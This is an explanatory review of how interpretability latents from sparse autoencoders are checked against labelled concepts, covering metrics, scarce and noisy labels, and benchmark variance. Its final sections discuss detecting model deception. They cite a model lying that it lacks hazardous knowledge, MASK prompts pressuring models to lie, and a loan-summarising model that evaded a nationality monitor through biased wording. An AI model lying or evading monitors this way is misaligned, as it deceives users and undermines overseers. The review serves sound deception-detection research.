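# Scarce and Noisy Concept Labels in the Validation of Interpretability Features

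## How a feature is checked against labelled examples

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations hold the information the model has extracted from the text so far, but a single number seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise. Researchers therefore try to rewrite activations in terms of units, or features, that do correspond to recognisable concepts, such as "medical advice" or "deception", and they attach a short description to each feature.

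The most direct way to check whether a feature's description is correct is to run the feature on texts already labelled for the concept and see whether it responds to those that contain the concept and not to the others. For many of the concepts that safety researchers care about most, such labels are missing or unreliable. The test is described here with reliable labels first, to make the effect of poor or missing ones easier to see.

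### From activations to described latents

The usual tool for the rewriting is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to reproduce another model's activations from a few ingredients at a time. Let $x$ be the list of $n$ activations at one token. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for Google's autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models, write the two halves of the network as

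$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

The encoder, on the left, turns $x$ into $M$ new numbers, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero and leaves none negative. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by a fixed direction (a column of $W_{dec}$) and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original activations. Training minimises

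$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the nonzero entries of $f(x)$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. Without that penalty, the autoencoder could use every direction on every token, and nothing in the training would favour directions with a single meaning. Other designs penalise the size of the entries or keep only the $K$ largest.

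Each of the $M$ units is a latent, and it "fires" on a token when its number is above zero. McDougall and colleagues prefer "latent" to "feature" because it distinguishes what the autoencoder has learned from the concepts that the model itself may use. The distinction matters because a latent can fail a test for a concept that the model represents well. McDougall and colleagues' autoencoders have between about 16,000 and a million latents, with training targets of 10 to 150 active at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes autoencoders for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with up to 34 million latents, fewer than 300 of them active on an average token.

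The training objective doesn't include concepts, so the latents have no names, and there are far too many for people to name by hand. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used another language model to describe them. They recorded latent activations over 10 million tokens of text. For each latent, they picked 40 snippets of 32 tokens on which it fired, highlighted the firing tokens, and asked the model for a short description. A million descriptions cost about $200. The model tends to write a specific phrase that misses weaker firings if it sees only the strongest ones, but it can write something too broad to be useful if the snippets are drawn evenly from all strengths.

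Paulo and colleagues then scored each description by having a second model use it to pick out the texts on which the latent fired. This is a reasonable filter, but it relies on a language model's reading of both the description and the texts. A check against concept labels replaces that reading with an independent record. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They treat a description as a hypothesis and grade the evidence for it. They count selected examples on which the latent fires as weak evidence, and correct predictions on unseen positive and negative examples as stronger evidence. The best evidence includes hard negatives, which are examples that come close to the concept without containing it.

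### Running the check

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, ran the check for 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models, and their procedure is a good template. It starts with the labelled texts. For each concept they had positives, ordinary negatives and, in the evaluation set, hard negatives that used a related word in a different sense. About 72 texts per concept served for the evaluation. (A language model wrote the positives, which is a complication of its own.)

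Next, the experimenter runs the model on each text and records the latent's activation at every token. The label applies to the whole text, so the experimenter has to combine these activations into one score, using the last token's value, the average or the maximum. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compared the three on a dataset of emotions in text and reported F1 scores (defined below) of 0.21 for the last token, 0.28 for the average and 0.45 for the maximum. The average does worse than the maximum because most tokens in a joyful passage score no higher for joy than tokens in a passage without any, and they dilute the few that score far higher. Those detectors were directions fitted with labels, so the size of the gap may be different for latents. The maximum also has a drawback, which is that one stray activation anywhere in a long text counts as a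 detection.

The pooled score then needs a threshold, above which the text counts as a detection. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark on artificial data, uses zero, so any activity counts as a detection. But Templeton and colleagues found that weak activations fit a latent's description less well than strong ones, which suggests that a higher threshold would often remove false positives. Wu and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the best F1. Goldberg and colleagues do the same on one set of texts and report the score on another, which is safer because tuning the threshold on the test texts inflates the latent's score.

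The final step is to count how often the latent's firing matches the labels. For example, a test set might have 1,000 correctly labelled texts, 100 of which contain the concept. If the latent fires on 80 texts, and 60 of those contain the concept, there are 60 true positives, 20 false positives, 40 false negatives and 880 true negatives.

- Precision is the share of firings that are correct: 60/80 = 0.75.
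- Recall is the share of positive texts on which the latent fires: 60/100 = 0.60.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.

Plain accuracy would be 94%, but a latent that never fires would still get 90%. F1 avoids this problem because it doesn't count the 880 true negatives.

AUROC, the other common measure, does without a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive text gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, if all one knows is whether the latent fired, AUROC comes to 0.79. Unlike F1, it does not depend on how common the concept is. Suppose the latent keeps behaving in exactly the same way, firing on 60% of positives and 2.2% of negatives, and only the mix of texts changes:

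| Share of texts with the concept | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 1% | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.79 |

In the bottom row, nearly four in five firings are false alarms, but AUROC does not show this. Most concepts are rare in ordinary text, so precision measured on a balanced test set can be badly misleading about how well a latent would work as a monitor. Wu and colleagues therefore reported F1 twice, once with half the texts positive and once with about 1% positive.

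### Which latent, and what it misses

A researcher can test the latent whose description names the concept, which checks the description, or search all the latents for the one that best fits the labels, which checks whether the autoencoder has any latent for the concept. In *AXBENCH*, latents chosen by description had a mean AUROC of 0.695, compared with 0.917 for latents chosen with the help of training labels. So a latent that separated the texts well usually existed, but the description often led to a different one. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives one example from its 113 labelled datasets, a latent that identified examples about Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 although its description referred to researchers and scientific authors.

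The 0.917 may be misleading, though. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model's activations, reached 0.914 on the same texts, so the best latent may have been tracking a telltale word. A search over many latents also turns up good matches by luck. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in image models, bigger autoencoders get better best matches for this reason alone. It corrects for this by subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder with random weights.

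Labelled positives matter most for recall. A researcher can estimate precision by reading the texts on which a latent fires, but those texts don't include the ones on which it should have fired and didn't. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 firings of each of four latents fit the latent's description. They said they had more trouble measuring recall, because it is hard to produce text about a concept in an unbiased way.

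Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, partly avoided the shortage of labelled examples by generating new ones. They showed a language model 15 snippets on which a latent fired, asked for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many made the latent fire. Of 1,347 latents whose descriptions scored very well on the usual automatic measure, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor generated text does not explain the misses, because human raters who did not know where the texts came from judged 79% of a sample of the texts that latents missed indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for real activating snippets. The 6% is a small share, but it probably understates the problem. The study had to drop most latents in its sample, which left a disproportionate number of simple ones, and it tested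 only texts that resemble those on which the latent already fires. A latent can fire on most such texts and still cover only a small part of the concept in its description. One latent in Kantamneni and colleagues' study detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French.

### What a probe adds

A latent can score badly because it is a poor detector, or because the activations at that layer do not contain the information, in which case no latent could have done better. A supervised probe helps to tell these cases apart. It is a simple classifier, typically a logistic regression, that uses concept labels to learn a weight for each of the $n$ numbers in the original activations $x$. In *AXBENCH* the probe averaged 0.940, compared with 0.695 for latents chosen by description, so the information was present but those latents did not isolate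 it.

Sparse autoencoders produce this pattern in two familiar ways. An autoencoder may split a concept across several latents, each of which fires on only part of it. A specialised latent may also absorb a general one, so that, for example, an "algebra" latent fires but the "mathematics" latent, which should also fire, does not. In both cases, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, an inactive latent is not evidence that the information is absent.

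A comparison between classifiers trained on latents and ordinary probes is fair only if both can use the same tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on groups of 128 latents, pooled over all tokens. These classifiers beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets when the probes used only the last token, but on only 8.7% when the probes could use all the tokens.

A high probe score shows only that the labels can be predicted from the activations, possibly through something other than the concept. In one of the same datasets, which contrasts human and AI-written text, a latent that fires mainly on punctuation reached 0.82 because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. The ordinary probe also responded to punctuation. When the probe and the latent both do badly, the model may not represent the concept at that layer, it may represent it in a form that a simple classifier cannot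 read, or the labels may be unreliable.

### What a label records

Labels also differ in the kind of fact they are meant to record. Some are about the text itself, such as whether it mentions a medicine. Anyone who can read the text can check such a label, and the label stays the same whichever model is under study.

A labeller cannot tell from the text alone whether a model believes its own statement is false, because that depends on the model's internal state. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a model that gets a recent event wrong because its training data ended too early. Its answer is false, but the model is only mistaken. A better-informed model could produce the same sentence while knowing it was false, and would need the opposite label. The labeller therefore needs evidence about each particular model and cannot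 reuse one model's labels for another.

It is easy to confuse labels for what a text describes with labels for what the model is doing. A latent described as "deception" might score very well on stories labelled for whether a character lies, but that would be very little evidence about whether it fires when the model itself is lying. Templeton and colleagues, who found latents of this sort in Claude, warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

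### Four faults in labels

The worked example assumed 1,000 correct labels. Real label sets fall short of that in four ways. Scarcity means there are too few labelled examples, usually too few positives, to estimate a score precisely. Annotator disagreement means different people give the same example different labels, whether or not anyone has made a mistake. A label error is a label that is wrong under the definition the dataset adopted. Circularity means a label's value depends on the feature, model or method it is supposed to test.

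A hypothetical set of forum posts is labelled for "gives medical advice", defined as telling the reader what to do about a health problem. Positive examples are scarce. Only four posts qualify, so a latent that fires on three of them has a recall of 0.75, and one more miss would lower it to 0.50. One post reads "Ginger tea always settles my stomach", and two careful annotators disagree about whether it tells the reader to do anything. Another tells the reader to take ibuprofen for a fever, but a tired annotator mislabels it as negative. To save time, the annotators are also shown the latent's activation beside each post and use it to decide doubtful cases, which makes those labels circular. Collecting 10,000 more posts would help with the scarcity but not with the other problems. A second reading would correct the ibuprofen label but would not resolve the disagreement about ginger tea. Even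 if the circular labels were plentiful, unanimous and mostly correct, the latent's score would still be too high, because the doubtful posts were labelled to match its activation.

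## Which concepts have labelled examples, and how many a check needs

More forum posts would have supplied the missing positive examples for medical advice, but more of the same data would not solve two other kinds of scarcity. Many concepts have no labelled texts. Others have thousands, but these all come from one or two kinds of situation, and a latent's score on them may be very different from its score elsewhere.

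### What the existing datasets cover

The 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected give a fair idea of what is available. Each poses a yes-or-no question about a text, and they come from 27 sources. Grouped by what the labels record, they look like this:

| What the label records | Datasets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Topic or type of a text or work | 26 | Is this news story about politics? |
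| Presence of a two-word phrase | 21 | Does "blood pressure" occur? |
| Facts about a named person | 15 | Is this person an actor? |
| Questions and answers | 13 | Is this answer to a science question correct? |
| Location of a place | 12 | Is this place in Texas? |
| Unwanted or machine-written text | 8 | Is this message spam? |
| Grammar and relations between sentences | 7 | Does one sentence follow from the other? |
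| Sentiment and emotion | 6 | Is this film review positive? |
| Moral judgements, and the length of a moral scenario | 5 | Is this excuse reasonable? |

The first, second, third and fifth rows make up about two thirds of the collection, and their labels are mostly easy to obtain. A text search can supply the phrase labels, and a database can supply people's occupations and the locations of places. The datasets closest to safety research cover toxic messages, hate speech, fake news and moral judgements, and their labels describe the text or the scenario in it. No dataset records whether a model is deceiving someone, flattering a user or hiding a goal.

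One dataset touches on mental states, with labels that record whether a reading-comprehension question is about someone's beliefs. The best latent that Kantamneni and colleagues found for it had an AUROC of only 0.638, and the latent's description referred to status or condition in technical and medical texts.

The count of 113 also overstates how many concepts a researcher can check. A single latent scored between 0.988 and 0.991 on three datasets, each meant to pick out a different news topic. It also scored 1.000 on the dataset about the length of moral scenarios, and Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was separating texts by length. Until researchers match the texts for length, a high score on those news datasets is very weak evidence that a latent detects the topic.

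Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. Even if each of the 113 datasets corresponded to a different latent, they would cover one latent in 145 in the smallest autoencoder and about one in 9,000 in the largest. Nearly all descriptions of latents therefore have no labelled dataset to check them against.

Vision research has the same problem on a smaller scale. Klotz and colleagues had human labels for 312 attributes of birds and 80 categories of everyday objects, and they point out that their method cannot match a latent to a concept without a label. An unmatched latent may be meaningless, or it may respond to something nobody labelled. A matching score therefore measures how many of the labelled concepts the autoencoder recovered, not what share of its latents are meaningful.

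### How precise a score the positives allow

The number of positives in a dataset limits how precisely we can measure recall. Suppose a latent fires on 60% of the positives in a random sample. For each number of positives, the table gives the 95% confidence interval for the latent's true recall and how many ordinary texts someone would have to read to find that many if the concept occurred in one text in 1,000.

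| Positives in the sample | 95% interval for recall | Texts to read |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.39 to 0.78 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 0.50 to 0.69 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 to 0.63 | 1,000,000 |

With 20 positives, the latent might miss well over half of the concept or less than a quarter of it. Extra negatives don't narrow this range, but they do help estimate the false alarm rate. Few people will read 100,000 texts to find 100 positives, so researchers usually look for shortcuts. A keyword search is much faster, but it finds only the positives that contain the keyword, which are probably the easiest for a latent to detect.

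Rarity may also prevent the autoencoder from learning the concept. Klotz and colleagues looked at the photographs that most strongly activated the latents matched to "purple underparts", and none of the top four showed a bird with purple underparts. They thought the photographs included too few such birds for the autoencoder to learn from. A failed check on a rare concept is therefore hard to interpret, because having few examples makes the autoencoder more likely to lack a latent for the concept and also makes the score less precise.

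In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, sparse autoencoders did not ease the shortage of labels. The autoencoders could have helped because, if some latent already corresponds to the concept, a few examples should be enough to find it, whereas an ordinary probe has to learn thousands of weights from the same examples. Kantamneni and colleagues used 20 training-set sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples. At each size, they simulated a practitioner who trains five ordinary kinds of classifier, keeps the one with the best validation score, and applies it to the test set. They then repeated this with classifiers trained on 16 or 128 latents added to the options. Averaged over the 113 datasets, the extra options gave no meaningful improvement at any size. The result was the same when they varied the share of positives from 5% to 95% and when they used a second model, Llama 3.1 8B.

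The comparison is less informative at the smallest sizes. With so few examples, most classifiers had a perfect validation score, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of the ones that used latents. The results at those sizes therefore depend as much on how a method is chosen with almost no data as on the latents themselves. The experiment limited only the training examples. Every test set had at least 100 examples, with an average of 1,945, so the researchers could measure precisely how well a classifier trained on four examples performed. Someone with only 20 positives in total can't measure performance that precisely.

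### What more datasets do for a benchmark

Many studies compare whole autoencoders by averaging over several concepts. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how much such averages vary when the autoencoder stays the same. Chanin ran each test in SAEBench, the standard test suite for sparse autoencoders, five times on one autoencoder with about 65,000 latents. Only the random seed changed between runs. The seed affects, for example, which examples or latents a test draws.

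| SAEBench test | Labelled datasets | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, larger version | 113 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, original version | 5 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 2 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 2 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| Descriptions graded by a language model | none | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |

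Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few latents, here just one, and measures its accuracy. The larger version uses Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets. Each of the two tests with two datasets switches off the latents tied to one concept and measures the effect on probes for that concept and others. Chanin advises against using either test, partly because their scores can get worse as an autoencoder gets more training.

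The last column answers a practical question, which is how far apart two autoencoders must be, after one run each, before the gap means anything. If one run has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two runs has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. Because Chanin estimated $s$ from only five runs, the 95% threshold uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s .$$

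A gap of 0.02 between two autoencoders could easily be noise on the five-dataset version, but it is much larger than the noise on the 113-dataset version.

Having more datasets may not account for all of this improvement, because the larger version also fits its classifiers more carefully. If each dataset contributed independent noise of the same size, going from 5 to 113 would divide the standard deviation by $\sqrt{113/5} \approx 4.8$, from 0.009 to about 0.002, which is close to the observed 0.001. With an autoencoder for Llama 3.1, however, Chanin found a standard deviation of 0.003 for both versions.

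Noise of this size can hide the differences that designers of autoencoders care about. Chanin trained four slightly different variants of one design, three times each. On the five-dataset version with a single latent, a different variant scored highest in each of the three rounds of training. The 113-dataset version showed a small but real difference between the variants. Its average is steadier, but it covers phrases, places and news topics, so it is very weak evidence of how the same autoencoder would do on deception.

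### Lucky matches in a large autoencoder

A shortage of labels is most dangerous when a researcher searches all the latents for the one that best fits the concept. Suppose there are 20 positives and 20 negatives, and imagine a latent that has nothing to do with the concept and fires on each text with probability one half. The number of texts it gets right, $X$, is the number of heads in 40 coin flips. The probability of getting at least 32 right, or 80%, is

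$$P(X \ge 32) = \sum_{k=32}^{40} \binom{40}{k}\, 2^{-40} \approx 0.00009 .$$

That would be an impressive result for a latent chosen in advance. But an autoencoder with 16,384 such latents would have about 16,384 × 0.000091 ≈ 1.5 of them scoring 80% or more by luck, and one with a million would have about 95. More labels lower the score that luck can reach:

| Labelled texts, half positive | Score that about 1.5 of 16,384 coin-flipping latents reach |
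|---|---|
| 40 | 32 right (80%) |
| 100 | 69 right (69%) |
| 400 | 238 right (60%) |

Real latents differ from coin flips in ways that can make a high score by luck either more or less likely. The most obvious difference is that a latent doesn't fire on most texts. A latent that never fires gets all 20 negatives right and all 20 positives wrong, for a score of 20. To reach 32, a latent must fire on at least 12 more positives than negatives. If it fires at random on 5% of texts, the probability of that is less than one in a hundred billion, so high scores by luck are much rarer than the coin-flip calculation suggests.

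Lucky precision is another matter. If a latent fires on exactly three of the 40 texts at random, all three are positive with probability

$$\binom{20}{3} \Big/ \binom{40}{3} \approx 0.115 .$$

Among 1,000 such latents, about 115 would have perfect precision. Ranking latents by precision on a small test set will put many of these at the top.

Many real latents also respond to similar things. This doesn't change the expected number of lucky matches, but the matches tend to come in clusters, so finding several latents that agree is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers also multiply the number of attempts when they try several thresholds, layers or ways of pooling tokens.

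The most troublesome departure is that real latents respond to properties of text such as length, punctuation or source. If the 20 positives all come from one website, a latent for that website's style will separate them perfectly from the negatives. Collecting another 1,000 positives from the same website won't expose the mistake.

Researchers can correct for lucky scores by picking the latent on one set of labelled texts and reporting its score on another, held-out set. A coin-flipping latent that got 32 of the first 40 texts right gets 20 of 40 new ones right on average, and its probability of reaching 32 again is still 0.00009. But splitting the labels leaves fewer for each step. If there are only 40 labelled texts and half go to each set, the researcher has 20 for picking the latent. About 97 of 16,384 coin-flipping latents would get at least 16 of those right, so the researcher may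 well pick a bad latent even if a good one exists. The other 20 texts then give a very imprecise score.

When labels are this scarce, it is often better to choose one latent in advance, based on its description, than to search for the best match. The researcher can then use all 40 labels to test that latent, and a score of 32 can be taken at face value because no search has inflated it. A researcher who does search can compensate by requiring a higher score. If each of 16,384 latents had a 50% chance of matching each label, the threshold would have to be 35 out of 40 to keep the probability that any of them reached it by luck below 5%.

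### Comparing with an untrained autoencoder

Klotz and colleagues' remedy, subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder, also corrects for the size of the search. With F1 averaged over all the concepts, the corrected score is

$$\Delta\text{MATCH} = F_1^{\text{trained}} - F_1^{\text{untrained}} .$$

The untrained autoencoder's score rose steadily as the autoencoder grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, for both image models and both datasets. After the subtraction, larger autoencoders no longer always scored higher. On the bird photographs, two of the four autoencoder designs tested on the image model CLIP had their best corrected scores at 256 and 512 latents.

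This method needs no assumption about coin flips, because the random latents see the same texts or images and go through the same search. It also shows how well latents can score without training, which held-out data does not. Chanin built an autoencoder with random weights and adjusted it to have as many active latents as a trained one. Classifiers using five of its latents scored 0.745 on the 113-dataset version of sparse probing, compared with 0.881 for the trained autoencoder. If guessing scores 0.5, the random autoencoder's lead over guessing is almost two thirds of the trained one's. Luck in the search can't explain this, since the classifiers were tested on texts they had not been trained on. More likely, the activations contain so much information about these concepts that even random combinations of them are informative.

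*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an even smaller gap. Autoencoders trained with one part frozen at random values came within 3–8% of fully trained ones on a similar test with five latents. These baselines are harder to beat than Chanin's, presumably because the rest of the autoencoder could adapt to the frozen part.

Which correction to use depends on the claim. A working detector for medical advice needs a good score on held-out texts, even if a random autoencoder could supply one too. To claim that training the autoencoder revealed the model's concepts, a researcher needs to show that it beats the random one. Neither correction removes matches with a property that merely occurs alongside the concept. Klotz and colleagues found that the corrected score for one autoencoder design kept improving up to 2,048 latents. But when they edited the photographs to change a single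 attribute, the matched latents responded best in small autoencoders and much worse in large ones.

### Covering the different kinds of situation

A dataset can have thousands of positive examples and still leave out most of the situations in which a concept occurs. In Kantamneni and colleagues' collection, only eight of the 113 datasets have a second test set that changes the situation, for example by translating the texts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The other 105 have only test texts that resemble the training texts.

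*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) offers the best evidence on how much this matters. The study trained probes for three concepts that a company might want to monitor: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether an assistant's reply could harm a person, and whether the reply does what the user asked. It tested them on 14 sets of conversations, each covering a different kind of situation. The four high-stakes sets were chatbot conversations, clinical documents, conversations between doctors and patients, and records of a model using software tools. The six instruction-following sets each had a different kind of failure, such as refusing a harmless request, contradicting a document the user supplied, or answering the previous question again.

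Language models wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 of them, with eight random draws at each size, and looked for the saturation point, the size after which doubling the data never adds more than 0.01 to the AUROC. The main results, for probes on Gemma 3 27B, were:

| | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation point | 110–170 | 110–350 | 350 to over 590 |
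| Examples for half the gain, all of the tested kind | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Examples for half the gain, all kinds mixed | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Share of the gain that remains without the tested kind | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| AUROC on other kinds after training on one kind | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

When all the training examples are of the kind being tested (second row), a probe for instruction-following needs 11 of them to make half of its total improvement, not many more than the other probes need. This suggests that the saturation points differ for some reason other than instruction-following being a harder concept. The large difference appears when the training set mixes all the kinds (third row). An example of a high-stakes clinical document also helps a probe recognise high-stakes chats, but an example of an unjustified refusal does little to help it recognise contradictions of a document, so most of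 a mixed set is of little use for any one kind. Checkervarty estimates that this lack of transfer accounts for 79% of the gap between instruction-following and the other two concepts, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The instruction-following tests had more kinds, six compared with four, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern. If it did, the mixed set would have needed about four times as many examples as the single-kind set for the other two concepts. It needed about twice as many for harmful replies and hardly any more for high-stakes situations. Machine-written examples don't explain the pattern either, because conversations from the same sources as the test sets gave the same order, with coverage explaining 66% of the gap.

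The choice of examples could matter more than their number. Checkervarty also had the language models write instruction-following examples from a general definition, without listing the kinds of failure. Averaged over the four models, 590 of these examples gave an AUROC of 0.71, the same as 80 examples written from a prompt that listed those kinds. That prompt drew on knowledge of how the test sets were built, which a researcher working on a new concept wouldn't have, so the result with 80 examples is closer to the best case for careful planning than to a typical one.

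The exact numbers are uncertain. The study has only three concepts, and a third of the fitted learning curves were too uncertain to place the half-way point within a factor of ten. The saturation point for harmful replies also moved past 590 on two of the three smaller models. The ranking of the concepts is more reliable because it held for all four models.

These results concern how many examples it takes to train a probe. Checking a latent is different because the autoencoder has already fixed what the latent responds to, and labels are needed only to measure it. Seven examples of one kind may be enough to get a probe halfway to its final score, but seven positives are far too few to estimate recall. The number needed for that follows from the confidence intervals above, which are the same for every concept.

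The importance of covering different kinds of example does carry over to testing. A latent described as "ignores the user's instruction" might fire on 90% of unjustified refusals and 10% of each of the other five kinds of failure. On a test set of 1,000 unjustified refusals, its recall would be 0.90, with a narrow confidence interval. On a set with equal numbers of all six kinds, it would be (0.90 + 5 × 0.10)/6 = 0.23. The researcher therefore needs to list the kinds before collecting examples, and to report recall for each kind as well as the average. Estimating each recall to within about 0.1 takes around 100 positives per kind, or 600 for this concept.

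Checking a latent for a concept like high-stakes takes labelled examples from each kind of text, even though training a probe on one kind is nearly enough for the others. A probe learns from labels to use whatever the examples have in common, but nothing in an autoencoder's training pushes a latent to be that general. The latent that detected "living room" in English mostly missed it in French, even though the concept is simple. A latent for high-stakes situations could likewise fire only on clinical documents, and a test set without chats or tool use would not reveal it.

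## Concepts that depend on what a model believes or intends

A careful reader can tell from a conversation whether it is high-stakes, but often can't tell whether it shows deception, because that depends on what the model believed. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports 190 cases in which Llama 3.3 70B, asked whether it knew the answer to a hazardous question, replied with exactly the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." In 78 of these cases, the model had shown elsewhere that it did know, so the reply was a lie. The other 112 replies were honest.

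Under a stricter definition of deception, a labeller also has to find out what the model was trying to achieve.

### Why the needed examples may be missing

Smith and colleagues think that labelling is the main bottleneck in research on deception detectors. Their argument has three premises:

1. To validate a detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, including examples of the kind of deception that worries them most.
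2. That kind is strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. Whether an example qualifies depends on the system's beliefs and intentions.
3. For current language models, the evidence often leaves those beliefs and intentions open.

They conclude that researchers currently lack the examples they need.

How certain researchers must be of the labels depends on what the detector is for. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) distinguishes two possible uses for lie detectors. An auditor looking for leads can use a detector that responds to misbehaviour in general, and only needs evidence that it helps catch bad behaviour. Someone who wants to say with 95% confidence that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal needs test cases in which researchers know what the model believes. Checking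 a latent's description is closer to the second use, because a latent that responds to something merely correlated with deception may help an auditor but would still be wrongly described as "deception".

Choosing to focus on strategic deception makes labelling harder. Smith and colleagues defend the choice by contrasting strategic deception with flattery, which also misleads people but which developers can measure from behaviour and train away. A strategically deceptive model might subvert such measurements, so a detector that reads the model's activations would be most useful for this kind of deception.

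Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Smith and colleagues treat a model as having a belief to the extent that attributing it helps to predict what the model does. Beliefs, desires and actions are related, so anyone who knows two of them can often guess the third. We can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, so its actions tell us something about its beliefs. We can't assume a similar set of desires for a language model, and in an ordinary conversation its only actions are what it says. If a person says that a cupboard is empty and then takes food out of it, the action shows that they didn't believe what they said, but if a chatbot makes two contradictory claims, we can't tell from them which one it believes.

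Smith and colleagues base their conclusion on the evidence available now and do not claim that detection is impossible. They accept that a model is usually easy to label when its written reasoning sets out a plan to deceive.

### Reflex or strategy

Smith and colleagues adapt levels of deception from a 1986 scheme for animal behaviour. At one level, a stick insect fools predators with the shape of its body and cannot stop doing so. At another, a dog whines as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden, but it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Only the level illustrated by a poker player counts as strategic. The player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude, and would play differently against someone who never folds.

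The dog is the hard case because its behaviour fits two explanations. The owner could test them by looking sceptical. If the dog keeps whining, it is probably repeating a habit. Researchers can run a similar test on a model by changing what the prompt says about the listener, but a single transcript doesn't contain the result.

A model that processes loan applications shows how this affects a label. Its developers trained it to summarise applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decisions. The training rewarded favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It might have planned to hide its reasons from the monitor, or it might have picked up the harsher wording as a habit, without a plan. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a habit, because the training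 was so narrow, but say that finding out would take an investigation.

The choice of label can reverse the ranking of two latents. Suppose a test set contains 100 misleading replies, of which 20 are strategic and 80 are trained reflexes. Latent A fires on exactly the 20 strategic replies, and latent B on exactly the 80 reflexes. If all 100 replies count as deception, A has a recall of 0.20 and B has 0.80. If only the strategic replies count, A has a recall of 1.00 and B has 0.

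### Lying or playing a part

Models trained to be honest assistants rarely deceive without encouragement, so researchers often put them in a story that gives them a reason to. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,500 such examples. Each pairs a proposition (for example, that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%) with a prompt that pressures the model to misstate whether it is true.

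Ren and colleagues find out what the model believes by asking it about the same proposition three times without the pressure, plus two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. If the answers are consistent, the researchers treat them as the model's belief, $B$. A judge model then works out what the model stated under pressure, $S$, and the example counts as a lie if $S \neq B$. Under this rule, a model with no consistent belief can't lie.

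Ren and colleagues' definition of lying also requires the speaker to intend that the listener accept the statement as true. They chose settings in which somebody could plausibly be misled, such as press statements and grant proposals, and they acknowledge that intent is part of this design and that their procedure doesn't measure it.

They did validate the rest. On 150 examples that they labelled by hand, the automatic procedure gave the same answer 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o whether it had told the truth, in a way meant to take it out of its persona, and its answers agreed with the labels in 83.6% of cases. This is decent evidence that the statements contradict what the model believes, but much weaker evidence of intent, because a model that had only been playing a role would also agree afterwards that its statements were untrue.

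In one MASK prompt that Smith and colleagues examined, the model is told that it is a secret service agent guarding classified material beneath the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the building's frequent power cuts would explain any gaps in the records. The President then asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said that they were, but included stage directions about its rigid posture and calm face. MASK's procedure would classify this response as a lie, whereas Smith and colleagues think the model was writing fiction.

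The label is especially fragile for this type of prompt. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which summarises MASK's prompt types, notes that this type has no belief questions because the prompt supplies the facts. The label therefore assumes that the model accepts those facts as true.

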